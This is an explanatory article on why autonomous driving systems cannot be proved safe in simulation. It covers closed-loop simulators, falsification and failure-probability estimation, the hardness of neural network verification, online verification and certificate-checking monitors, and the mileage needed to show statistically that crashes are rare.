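# Verifying autonomous driving systems in simulation: why it is intractable and what is done instead

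## What is checked when a driving system is tested in simulation?

A driving system is the hardware and software that drives a car without a human. Its makers design it for an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it should work. Before it carries passengers, makers and regulators want evidence that it will rarely cause harm. Driving on real roads gives some evidence, but critical situations are dangerous to stage and hard to repeat. Simulation therefore remains the main approach, according to *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024).

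A simulator is a program that computes how traffic on a stretch of road unfolds. The driving system under test controls one car, the ego vehicle, and the simulator moves everything else. Each run shows only one way the traffic could unfold, but makers and regulators want to know about all possible runs, or at least how often they would end badly.

### One run, step by step

A simulation runs in closed loop when the ego vehicle's actions change what happens next. An open-loop test instead replays a recorded drive and compares the system's plans with what the human driver did. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a contest for driving systems, uses closed loop because a small planning error can change later observations and risks. For example, if a car drifts half a metre to the left, it should get a different camera image a moment later, but a recording doesn't contain that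 image.

The loop in *DecoupleGS* (2026), a simulator for systems that drive from camera images, is a good specimen. The tester sets the scene: the street, the positions and speeds of all the cars, and a time limit. At every time step the program then does the following:

1. It renders the images that the ego vehicle's cameras would record from the current position.
2. It passes the images and a navigation command to the driving system, which returns the path it intends to drive.
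3. It moves the ego vehicle along that path, using a simple model of how a car steers and rolls.
4. It moves the other cars. A behaviour model, the part of a simulator that decides how other road users move, finds each car's neighbours (the ego vehicle included) and picks a lane and an acceleration by fixed rules.

The run ends at a crash or at the time limit. The output is a driving score and the minimum time to collision. The time to collision at any moment is how long the ego vehicle would take to crash if speeds stayed the same, and the minimum is the lowest value during the run.

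Other simulators implement the same components differently. In *RECAST* (2026), the tester can skip the images and give the driving system the positions and speeds of objects directly. The ego vehicle executes only the first few points of each plan before the system has to plan again. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a generative video model produces the camera images for the driving system, which is also a neural network. For AlpaSim, the open-source simulator behind the contest, NVIDIA built the driver, renderer, traffic, controller and physics as separate programs coordinated by a central one, so a tester can replace one and keep the rest. *OmniDreams* replaced the renderer in this way to isolate its effect on how the same system drives. A test result therefore applies to the driving system and simulator together, and may change with a different renderer.

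The scoring program can also have bugs. On October 22, 2026, the contest's organisers corrected a check that had been reporting false failures, re-evaluated the existing official results and updated the leaderboards. An earlier version could report violations in some scenes even when the ego vehicle followed the reference path.

### The problem in symbols

The standard notation comes from *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which covers aircraft as well as cars. The notation uses five symbols: x, p, f, s and ψ.

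The disturbance, x, is everything the tester varies in a run, such as another car's manoeuvre, a pedestrian's path or noise in a sensor. It usually extends over time, so if the tester sets one other car's acceleration ten times a second for 20 seconds, x is a list of 200 numbers. The probability model p(x) gives the likelihood of each disturbance in the real environment and comes from expert judgement or data.

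The simulator, with the driving system inside it, is a function f. It turns a disturbance into a history of the scene, s:

s = f(x)

The driving system and the rest of the environment stay fixed, so only x can change the outcome. Since f allows only one history per disturbance, x has to include every random number the programs draw. The starting state alone does not determine the history. NVIDIA shows four AlpaSim runs that start from the same state but unfold differently because the ego vehicle or the other cars moved differently.

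The last symbol is the safety property, ψ, a precise condition that a run must satisfy, such as "no collision". The notation s ∈ ψ means that the history s satisfies the property, and s ∉ ψ means that it does not. Strictly, a safety property rules out a bad event, and a single run can refute it. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is instead a liveness property, because a run that has not arrived yet might still do so. Since "no collision" concerns both the ego vehicle and everyone around it, it cannot be checked on the driving system alone, so f has to include the simulator.

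Corso and colleagues then distinguish three tasks. Falsification is the search for one disturbance that makes the system violate the property:

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Such an x is a counterexample. It gives engineers something to repair, but it may involve a manoeuvre that hardly any driver would ever make. Most-likely failure analysis deals with that by looking for the most probable counterexample:

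maximise p(x) over all x with f(x) ∉ ψ

Failure probability estimation asks how often the system fails when disturbances occur as often as the model p says:

P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the run violates the property and 0 if it does not, and E is the average over disturbances drawn from p. This is the number that matters for acceptance and certification, and estimating it is the most demanding of the tasks. A method that finds where failures lie and how likely they are also finds counterexamples and can identify the most likely one, as *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) explains. Finding counterexamples is not enough to estimate the failure probability, because falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent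 Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), and one failure gives little information about how many others there are.

### Proof and testing, white box and black box

None of these tasks proves that a system is safe. Formal verification would do so by proving mathematically that f(x) ∈ ψ for every permitted x. There would then be no counterexample to find, and P_fail would be zero. Engineers use "verification" more loosely for showing that a system meets its written requirements, and "validation" for showing that it does its intended job in its intended surroundings. A system can pass verification and fail validation if its requirements are wrong. Corso and colleagues use "validation" for the testing of complete systems in simulated surroundings. They count a system as safe if adequate exploration has found no failure, or if the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold.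 A system can meet either criterion and still have a failure that nobody has found.

A proof requires a white box, a system whose workings someone can write down and reason about. A tester can run and observe a black box, but its internals are unknown or too complex to reason about. Even a manufacturer with all the code and parameters of its own neural network may have to treat the network as a black box. Researchers have proved properties of small networks from their parameters, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for such techniques. Li and colleagues call model-based verification of whole driving systems "virtually impossible".

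### A car cuts in

The proof is easy in the following case. The ego vehicle is on a motorway when a slower car from the next lane moves in ahead of it, leaving a gap g, and then holds its speed. The ego vehicle is closing on it at speed Δv. The ego vehicle's driving system reacts after time τ and then brakes at a constant rate a.

During the reaction time the gap shrinks by Δv·τ. Once the brakes act, the closing speed falls steadily to zero, which takes Δv/a seconds, and the gap shrinks by another Δv²/(2a). After that the ego vehicle is no faster than the car in front. It avoids a collision exactly when

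g > Δv·τ + Δv²/(2a)

With a closing speed of 10 m/s, a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the right-hand side is 5 + 8.3 = 13.3 m.

In the notation above, x is the pair (g, Δv), ψ is "the gap never reaches zero", and safety is an explicit function of x. If the operational design domain excludes gaps under 15 m and closing speeds over 10 m/s, the right-hand side is at most 13.3 m, because it grows with Δv. Every permitted gap is larger than that, which proves without running a simulation that the system is safe for all of the infinitely many permitted cut-ins.

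The three tasks are just as easy. The closing speed is still 10 m/s, but the 15 m limit no longer applies, and gaps are assumed to follow a bell curve with an invented mean of 40 m and standard deviation of 10 m. Any gap below 13.3 m is a counterexample. The most likely failure is at a gap just under 13.3 m, because the curve rises towards 40 m. The failure probability is the area under the curve to the left of 13.3 m, which is about 0.4%, or one in 260 cut-ins.

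UNECE, a United Nations commission, uses a version of this formula in UN Regulation 157, its rules for automated lane-keeping systems. The system must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in whenever the time to collision exceeds v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s, where v_rel is the closing speed. Multiplying by v_rel gives the formula above with τ = 0.35 s and a = 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the critical gap is 11.8 m. The requirement applies only if the other car keeps its lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s.

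The regulation uses such formulas to separate the accidents that a system must prevent from those that nobody could expect it to prevent, as the European Commission's Joint Research Centre explains in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. The formula therefore sets a standard, but it doesn't show whether a given system meets it. The same one-line proof could show that only if the system behaved like the formula, with a fixed τ and a fixed a.

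### How the formula disappears

Real driving systems do not behave like that. Alpamayo 1, the driving model NVIDIA released with AlpaSim, is a 10-billion-parameter neural network that turns camera images into a planned path. No part of it corresponds to τ. When and how hard it brakes may depend on the light, the colour of the other car and anything else in view. In principle one could still write the smallest gap as a function of x by writing out the whole network, but the expression would be far too long to reason with.

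Requirements about images are also hard to state precisely. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) considers the requirement that a car detect and avoid every pedestrian in an image. To prove it, one would have to define the set of all images that contain pedestrians, and no exact definition exists. The paper instead states the requirement over the simulator's settings, which list the pedestrians and their positions. For every setting, the network must respond correctly to the image that the simulator makes from it. The paper proves a similar requirement for a toy example. But the requirement is precise only because it is defined through the simulator, so "pedestrian" means whatever the simulator draws as one.

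The formula assumed that the other car held its speed. If a behaviour model learned from recordings of real traffic controls that car instead, the car may speed up, brake or abandon the manoeuvre, depending on what the ego vehicle has just done. The ego vehicle's action in turn depends on the images, which depend on where the other car is. The closing speed Δv, which was an input to the formula, now changes at every step of the loop.

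Last, ordinary simulator code replaces the equation for the physics. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, show that even with no neural network involved, only a few of the boundaries between crash and no crash can then be worked out by hand. They rebuilt the regulation's cut-in in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. They could still calculate, for example, how slowly the other car must move sideways for the ego vehicle to pass it before it gets in the way. With a gap of 20 m, a speed difference of 40 km/h and cars 5 m long, the limit is about 0.6 m/s by their formula. They write that "simulation is needed" to find the boundaries in general.

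They then ran the same cut-ins with five driver models, varying the speeds, the gap and the sideways speed. At low speeds the share of runs that ended in a crash went from 3% with SUMO's own model to 25% with the regulation's model of a competent and careful human driver. The model built on the regulation's cut-in formula came out at 15%. (These are shares of the combinations tried. They are not failure probabilities, since no p(x) weighted the combinations by how often they occur on the road.)

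SUMO's figure is low because its lane-change code adjusts the speeds of both cars as soon as one of them begins to move over, overriding the braking that the driver model has computed. SUMO also has no proper reaction time. As a result, τ in the formula is almost zero. SUMO's developers wrote the code this way to keep simulated traffic flowing smoothly. SUMO also does not detect side collisions, so for some of the runs Alms and colleagues added their own test, using outlines a few centimetres larger than the cars.

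With all three replacements in place, f is still a well-defined function, so anyone with the software can choose a disturbance, run it and check the result against ψ. But we no longer know how f behaves for disturbances that haven't been run. The formula guaranteed that if a gap of 14 m is safe, every larger gap is too, but the simulator gives no such guarantee. A run at 20 m shows only whether a 20 m gap is safe in that light and that traffic, and 21 m needs another run or an extra assumption about f.

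## Why can a driving system not be proved safe like other software?

Engineers have proved some large pieces of ordinary software correct. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years, according to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021).

People who call it intractable to prove a driving system safe can mean any of four things. Nobody has a usable description of everything in the simulation loop. Checking a neural network is hard in the worst case. Driving networks are much larger than those proof tools can handle. And no car can satisfy the requirement "never collides", because another driver can always force a crash. Better tools and faster computers help with the size of the networks, but they can't provide the missing description or make it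 possible to guarantee that a car never collides.

### A proof needs a description of the whole loop

The proof of seL4 starts from source code and a written specification. A proof that f(x) ∈ ψ for every permitted disturbance x would need both for f, which contains the driving system, the renderer, the behaviour model and the physics. A company may own all of that code, but a proof tool also needs a formal semantics, which defines mathematically what each instruction does, and must be able to express the kind of motion the code computes.

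Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, tried to write down a model far simpler than any simulator, in which a few cars drive forward on a straight road and each observes the others with a short delay. They could not state this problem in any of the nine tools they considered, all built to verify systems that combine software and physics. They add that companies model most such systems in Simulink and Stateflow, two graphical tools without formal semantics.

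Neural networks pose a different problem because they lack a specification, as the pedestrian requirement in the previous section showed. There is little doubt about what a network computes, since it is a long list of multiplications, additions and simple functions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that vision networks may be "intrinsically unverifiable" for the properties that matter to a car's safety. They are more hopeful about other networks, such as those that plan a path, because engineers can in principle formulate properties for them.

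Proofs about vision networks usually establish pointwise robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for one image and for every image that differs from it by tiny changes to the pixels. Bloomfield and colleagues do not accept this as evidence that a whole system is robust. A proof about one photograph of a pedestrian doesn't cover a different pedestrian, or the same pedestrian one step further to the left.

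If a proof treats f as a black box instead of using a description of it, it has to try every input, because any input left out might be the one that fails. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that, for language models, the number of queries grows in the worst case in proportion to the number of possible inputs. In the driving example from the previous section, the disturbance is a list of 200 accelerations for one other car. Even if each acceleration could take only ten values, a proof would need 10²⁰⁰ runs.

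### Hard in the worst case

Suppose we do have a full description and an exact property, and we only want to check one network. Many networks consist of layers of ReLU nodes. Each node computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. To check such a network, we set limits on the inputs (the permitted situations) and on the outputs (the bad answers), then determine whether any permitted input produces a bad answer.

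*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is NP-complete. We can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, and every other problem whose solutions we can check quickly can be rewritten as a question about a ReLU network. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves all such problems without the running time exploding as they grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

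The difficulty is that each node can be either positive or zero. Once we fix the state of every node, we have a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve quickly. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The proof shows how to turn a well-known hard puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has variables that are true or false, and clauses such as "a or b or not c". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues build the network as follows:

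1. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c.
2. Each clause with the three terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)). If all three terms are 0, y is 0. If one, two or three of them are 1, y is exactly 1.
3. A final node adds up the values of all the clauses. The output limit requires this sum to equal the number of clauses.

A network's inputs can also be fractions, so a few extra nodes restrict them to values very close to 0 or 1. The network can then produce the required output only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that quickly answered every question about ReLU networks would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

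This result covers all possible networks, including ones built to be difficult, so it doesn't show that any particular network is too hard to verify. Katz and colleagues themselves proved several properties of 45 networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. One property was that the network always reports "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Their algorithm could ignore many of the nodes during the search, so it had far fewer than 2³⁰⁰ cases to check.

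The same checks originally took between seconds and days, and some never finished, but they have since become easy. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per check. The competition also included 100 random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, turned into networks, and four tools solved every one.

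Because verification is hard, most tools don't always give an answer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the usual compromise as sound but incomplete, meaning that the property holds if the tool reports a proof, but the tool may also report "unknown". For instance, a tool can compute a larger set that contains all the true outputs but has a much simpler shape. If the larger set contains no bad outputs, neither does the true set. If it does contain one, the true set may or may not, and the tool can split the inputs into smaller regions and try again.

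Verifying the whole loop is harder in the worst case than verifying the network alone. A car under computer control is a hybrid system: it combines continuous motion with sudden switches, such as the switch from cruising to braking. The reachability problem is to determine whether a system can ever get into a bad state. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1995) proved that this problem is undecidable for hybrid systems in general, even for some with very simple motion. This means that no algorithm can solve it correctly for all of them, however long it runs. Roughly, a continuous quantity can store a whole number n of any size, for example as 1/2ⁿ, and the system can add one to n by halving that quantity. With two such counters, a hybrid system can imitate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

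Undecidability matters little for a simulation, though, because each run ends at a time limit and a digital computer stores each number with finitely many digits. The number of possible runs is therefore finite, and trying all of them would settle the question, but 10²⁰⁰ runs are too many to try in practice. As with NP-complete problems, individual hybrid systems can still have short proofs, such as the one for the car that cuts in.

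### How large a network the tools can handle

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for it. Alpamayo 1, the NVIDIA driving model from the previous section, has 10 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as VGGNet16.

The gap is larger than that ratio because the 18 properties concerned only small changes to the pixels of individual photographs, in some cases to a single pixel. Language models and many recent driving models are also harder to verify because they are transformers, which contain more complicated functions than ReLU. In one of the competition's benchmarks, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers, but these have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and Alpamayo 1 is more than 100,000 times as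 large as either.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may not expose tools that report false proofs. On other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's results as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one such result, including the winner, which had one. Whether a reported proof can be trusted therefore also depends on the program that produced it.

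*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works with a larger transformer, the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2. It certifies the behaviour of individual attention layers, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input. This is much weaker than a proof about the whole model's output.

Three of the competition's benchmarks are closer to driving:

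| Task | Network | Result of the winning tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognise a traffic sign despite small pixel changes | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, mostly restricted to the values +1 and −1 | 0 proofs and 36 counterexamples in 45 cases |
| Keep detecting an object despite small pixel changes | Simplified object detector for images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 proofs in 72 cases |
| Estimate the distance to a car in a generated camera image | Image generator and distance estimator joined together, up to 68 million parameters | 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples in 21 cases |

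The distance task is the most interesting for simulation because the tool also analyses the network that generates the image. The input is five numbers, one for the distance and four for the rest of the scene. The tool can therefore cover every image that the generator produces within a small range of those numbers.

Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 57% of the test images correctly, while ordinary training reaches well over 90%. The winning tool could prove that the network would still classify 35% of the images correctly after small changes to the pixels.

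The size limit may well keep rising, given how far the ACAS Xu checks have come. But nearly all of these proofs cover a single pass through a network. A 20-second run at ten steps a second uses the driving network 200 times, with the rest of the simulator's computations in between. Some tools can handle such loops. CORA, for example, can check whether a network controlling a car keeps a safe distance for a set time. But each step starts from the enlarged set of possible states left by the step before, so the sets tend to grow until they include a crash that could never happen.

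### Other drivers can force a crash

Even with a perfect description of the loop and unlimited computing power, we could not prove "no collision", because the property is false. If the ego vehicle is waiting in a queue at a red light and a lorry drives into it from behind, no driving system could have prevented the crash. A counterexample exists as long as the manoeuvres in x are unrestricted.

One can prove only a conditional statement, that the ego vehicle does not collide if other road users keep to certain behaviors. The value of the proof therefore depends largely on those conditions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules, states them in terms of who would be to blame for a crash. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, point out that the issue also matters legally. A German law of 2021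 requires automated vehicles to have an accident prevention system and specifies what they must protect first when damage is unavoidable, so someone has to determine which collisions are avoidable.

Assumptions about other drivers are not the only ones. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions behind the usual proofs about vehicles:

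- The system knows the state of the world, such as the positions of all relevant obstacles, at least to within some margin of error.
- The designer knows what every vehicle and person might do in each state. The model may allow several actions, but it must not leave any out.
- The designer knows the physics well enough to predict what each action does to positions and speeds.

Their example is a car that approaches a stop sign. It has speed v, brakes at rate b, accelerates at rate A at most, and makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The car may always brake. It may accelerate only if its distance d to the sign satisfies

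2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

The condition guarantees that the car can still stop in time even if it accelerates until its next decision. With v = 10 m/s, b = 6 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the car may accelerate only if it is at least 9.7 m from the sign, compared with the 8.3 m it needs to stop from 10 m/s. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, can then confirm that the car never passes the sign, no matter how many decisions it makes.

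On a real road, all three assumptions can fail. The distance d is not an input to the driving system, which has to find the sign in a camera image and may miss it. The model contains no other road users, so it doesn't cover a car that pushes the ego vehicle over the line. And if the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 3 m/s², stopping takes 16.7 m, so the car runs the stop sign even though the proof contains no mistake.

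Fulton and colleagues tried to connect such a proof to images. Their program finds the important objects in a video game by comparing the screen with stored pictures of them, then blocks any action that would break the proved rule. They say their method does not make the picture matching reliable. They want vehicles to check their assumptions continually while driving, because a rule derived from the wrong physics is wrong.

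### Checking each manoeuvre on the road

A proof that covers every situation in advance may be out of reach, but the car can check the one situation it is in. This is the idea of online verification. It uses reachability analysis, which computes all the states that a system could get into according to a mathematical model. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*, add such a check to an ordinary path planner. It works like this:

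1. The planner proposes a path. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
2. The checker computes every place that each other road user could occupy in the next few seconds, assuming that they obey the traffic rules and the laws of physics.
3. It looks for a fallback, a manoeuvre that leaves the proposed path after a short stretch and brings the car to a safe stop without touching any of those places.
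4. If it finds one, the car drives the short stretch and the checker starts again. If not, the car carries out the fallback from the previous round.

If the ego vehicle has a valid fallback when it sets off, it will always have one. To see how the check works, suppose another car is 30 m ahead, travelling at 10 m/s, and can brake at no more than 8 m/s². That car will travel at least 6.25 m before it stops, so the ego vehicle has 36.25 m in which to stop. The ego vehicle reacts after 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². At 17 m/s it needs 32.6 m, so a fallback exists. At 20 m/s it would need 43.3 m, so the checker would reject a plan that led to that speed.

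Pek and colleagues tested their method on critical situations recorded in city traffic. The car followed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored all other road users.

The guarantee is that the car will not cause an accident, but others still can. It depends on the sensors detecting every road user, the car following its path within a known error, and the assumptions about what others can do being correct. In the example, if the car ahead hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the ego vehicle has only 30 m to stop, and its fallback from 17 m/s ends in a crash.

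Looser assumptions would cover more of these cases but would also enlarge the areas that the ego vehicle must avoid. If the checker allows for a pedestrian stepping off the pavement at any moment, the car may hardly be able to move through a town. Zhao and colleagues rate road tests as the most realistic, followed by simulation tests and then the models behind formal methods. They see it as an advantage of formal methods that a small change to the driving system often needs only a small change to the proof. With online checks, a new planner needs no new proof as long as the checker stays the same.

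### A small monitor that checks evidence

With online verification, engineers no longer have to trust the planner, but they still have to trust perception, the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects. Aircraft have an easier version of this problem. The Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within safe limits. That works if control is the complicated part, but in a car, perception is more complicated than control and makes more errors.

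Jackson and colleagues argue that a simple monitor could not do its own perception. Suppose a monitor uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and it is snowing. If the monitor brakes whenever a few pulses return early, it will stop for snowflakes, but if it ignores those pulses, it may hit a motorcycle. A program that can tell snowflakes from a motorcycle is likely to be too complex to verify.

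In their design, the driving system has to supply the evidence instead. Along with each proposed action it sends a certificate, a selection of lidar points signed by the sensor so that nobody can forge them. Each point shows that the straight line from the sensor to that point is free. To drive on, the driving system removes the points that it thinks are snow and sends the rest. The monitor then checks that:

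- every point is at least one stopping distance away;
- the points extend across the whole width and height of the lane;
- no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

If all of this holds, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. The method works because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as in NP-complete problems.

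The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automatic solver to check the geometry for up to 100 points. They also tested it on a one-tenth-scale model car. When they used confetti as snow, the monitor let the car keep driving. They then made the controller wrongly delete the points on some plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left a gap in the certificate, and the monitor rejected it.

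The guarantee here depends on the lidar, the brakes, the car's low-level control and a correct stopping distance. The monitor doesn't detect a tall, thin pole, and it can't tell a paper bag from a rock. It also needs the lane's position, which requires a separate certificate whose monitor the team had not yet verified. It checks each scan separately, so it does not predict that a car from a side street will be in the way two seconds later.

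Networks that go straight from camera images to a path are also a problem for the design, because it assumes that the driving system can justify its action with evidence that a simple program can check. Jackson and colleagues accept this as a fundamental limitation.

### Cheaper proofs about ordinary code

A proof about ordinary code can show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Proofs take effort to write, which is a good reason to keep a monitor down to 32 lines. Language models can reduce that effort by doing work that people used to do by hand.

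In *ConVer* (2026), language models write a contract for each part of a program, stating what that part requires and guarantees, and a separate tool checks the result. The best of three models, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, succeeded on 7 of 11 programs from a set of verification challenges. All three failed on the same four, which needed complicated conditions that hold across several parts of the program.

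In driving systems, making proofs easier to produce mostly helps with the first obstacle, the missing description, and only for the parts that are ordinary code. Engineers could then verify a larger monitor, the checker in an online method, or the program that scores a simulation run. They would still have to write down what the code should do, and a proof about the scoring program doesn't guarantee that its definition of a crash is correct.

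Language models help indirectly with the problem of network size, by writing better tools. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It settled 3,108 cases to the winner's 3,164, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong. But the worst-case theorems hold for any tool, and a proof that takes less computation still needs an assumption about the lorry behind the ego vehicle.

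## How many runs are needed if the simulator can only be sampled?

A tester who cannot reason about the simulator f can still run it many times and look at the results. The number of runs needed to be certain that no permitted disturbance causes a crash grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If the tester only wants to show that crashes are rare, the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but showing that crashes are rarer takes more runs.

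### Covering every input

We learn more from a run without a collision if we also record how close it came to one. Robustness measures by how much a run satisfies the safety property (positive) or violates it (negative). In the cut-in example with a closing speed of 10 m/s, the robustness is the gap minus 13.3 m.

Suppose the tester doesn't know that formula, but does know that robustness changes by at most 1 m for each 1 m change in the gap. A run with a robustness of at least 2 m then rules out a collision for every gap up to 2 m smaller or larger. Ten such runs, at gaps of 17, 21, 25 and so on up to 53 m, cover every gap from 15 to 55 m.

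The same argument works for any number of inputs d:

1. Rescale each input so that it goes from 0 to 1. The permitted disturbances then fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1.
2. Let L be the most that robustness can change when no input changes by more than one unit. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.)
3. If a run has robustness of at least m, robustness cannot fall below zero until some input has changed by more than m/L. The run therefore covers a small cube with sides of length 2m/L.
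4. Filling the large cube takes L/2m small cubes along each side, or about (L/2m)^d runs in total.

In the example, one unit is the whole range of 40 m, so L is 40 m, m is 2 m and L/m is 20. That gives 10 runs for one input, 100 for two and 10^d for d inputs. At 20 seconds per run, 10,000 simulators working in real time would need about seven and a half months for ten inputs and 63 years for twelve. The list of 200 accelerations again requires 10²⁰⁰ runs.

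Choosing the runs more cleverly doesn't reduce the number needed in the worst case. If every run has robustness m and there are fewer than (L/2m)^d runs, some disturbance is further than m/L from all the tested ones. A simulator with the same L could produce the same results and still have the car crash at that disturbance. Fewer runs are enough only if robustness is well above m for most disturbances, because each run then covers a larger region of disturbances.

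### When L is unknown

For a real driving system, the tester doesn't know L and can't determine it from the runs, because the steepest change observed between two runs is only a lower bound on L. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) concludes that guarantees over all states of a black box are generally infeasible without such a constant.

Even when L exists, it can be very large. If each step can enlarge a small difference by 5%, a 20-second run of 200 steps can enlarge it by a factor of about 17,000.

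Robustness may also jump, in which case no finite L exists. For example, a system might brake for a pedestrian only if its confidence in the detection is above some threshold. A slightly darker coat could push the confidence just below the threshold, and a car that would have stopped 5 m short would hit the pedestrian. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes the same problem for models of the world written as code. It derives a covering bound for the difference between such a model and the true system, which applies as long as both change smoothly. The bound doesn't cover a mode that resets the system, because no finite L is large enough there, and all of the danger the paper measures is in that mode.

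If the simulator's output can change abruptly at any input, no finite number of runs can rule out a failure. The tester can still show that failures are improbable.

### How many crash-free miles show that crashes are rare

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each run, and the tester draws the disturbances independently from the probability model p(x). The chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. For 95% confidence, N must be large enough to make this chance at most 5%:

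(1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, so N ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If the true failure probability were p or higher, that many runs would all pass at most one time in twenty. The formula contains neither the number of inputs d nor L, so jumps do not affect it.

The same formula works with miles in place of runs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile for human drivers, from Michigan crash data. A driving system must drive one million miles without a crash to show that its crash rate is no higher.

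Deaths are much rarer. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to safety* (2016) that, at the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, demonstrating reliability would take 275 million miles of road testing without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The US rate has since been around 1.1 to 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, the requirement would fall to about 215 million miles.

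A system with failure rate p per mile fails once in 1/p miles on average, but it has about a 37% chance of driving that distance without a failure. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proves a version of this and concludes that 1/p samples cannot reliably distinguish a faulty system from a perfect one. The paper also calls for a much stricter target than human performance, one death per billion hours, and puts the required distance at 30 billion miles. That distance is 1/p, and 95% confidence would take 90 billion miles.

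### Measuring the rate and showing an improvement

Real systems do crash, so the tester usually has to estimate a rate from a count. The plain method, called Monte Carlo, divides the number of failures by the number of runs. The typical relative error of this estimate is

√((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np)

as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, also derive. Since Np is the expected number of failures, only failures improve the estimate. For a 95% interval of plus or minus 20%, the tester has to see (1.96/0.2)² = 96 of them, which for deaths at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles.

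Showing that a system is better than human drivers can take longer still. Suppose it really has 20% fewer deaths per mile. In 5 billion miles we would expect 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the system. Random variation in a count of 43 is typically about its square root, 6.6, so a difference of 11 is only just significant. A test of that length would detect the improvement about half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of detecting it requires 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the improvement is 5%.

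The table gives their results for deaths, and what the same formulas give for the Michigan crash rate.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Crashes (3.00 per million miles) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, if there are no failures | 1 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 32 million miles | 8.8 billion miles |
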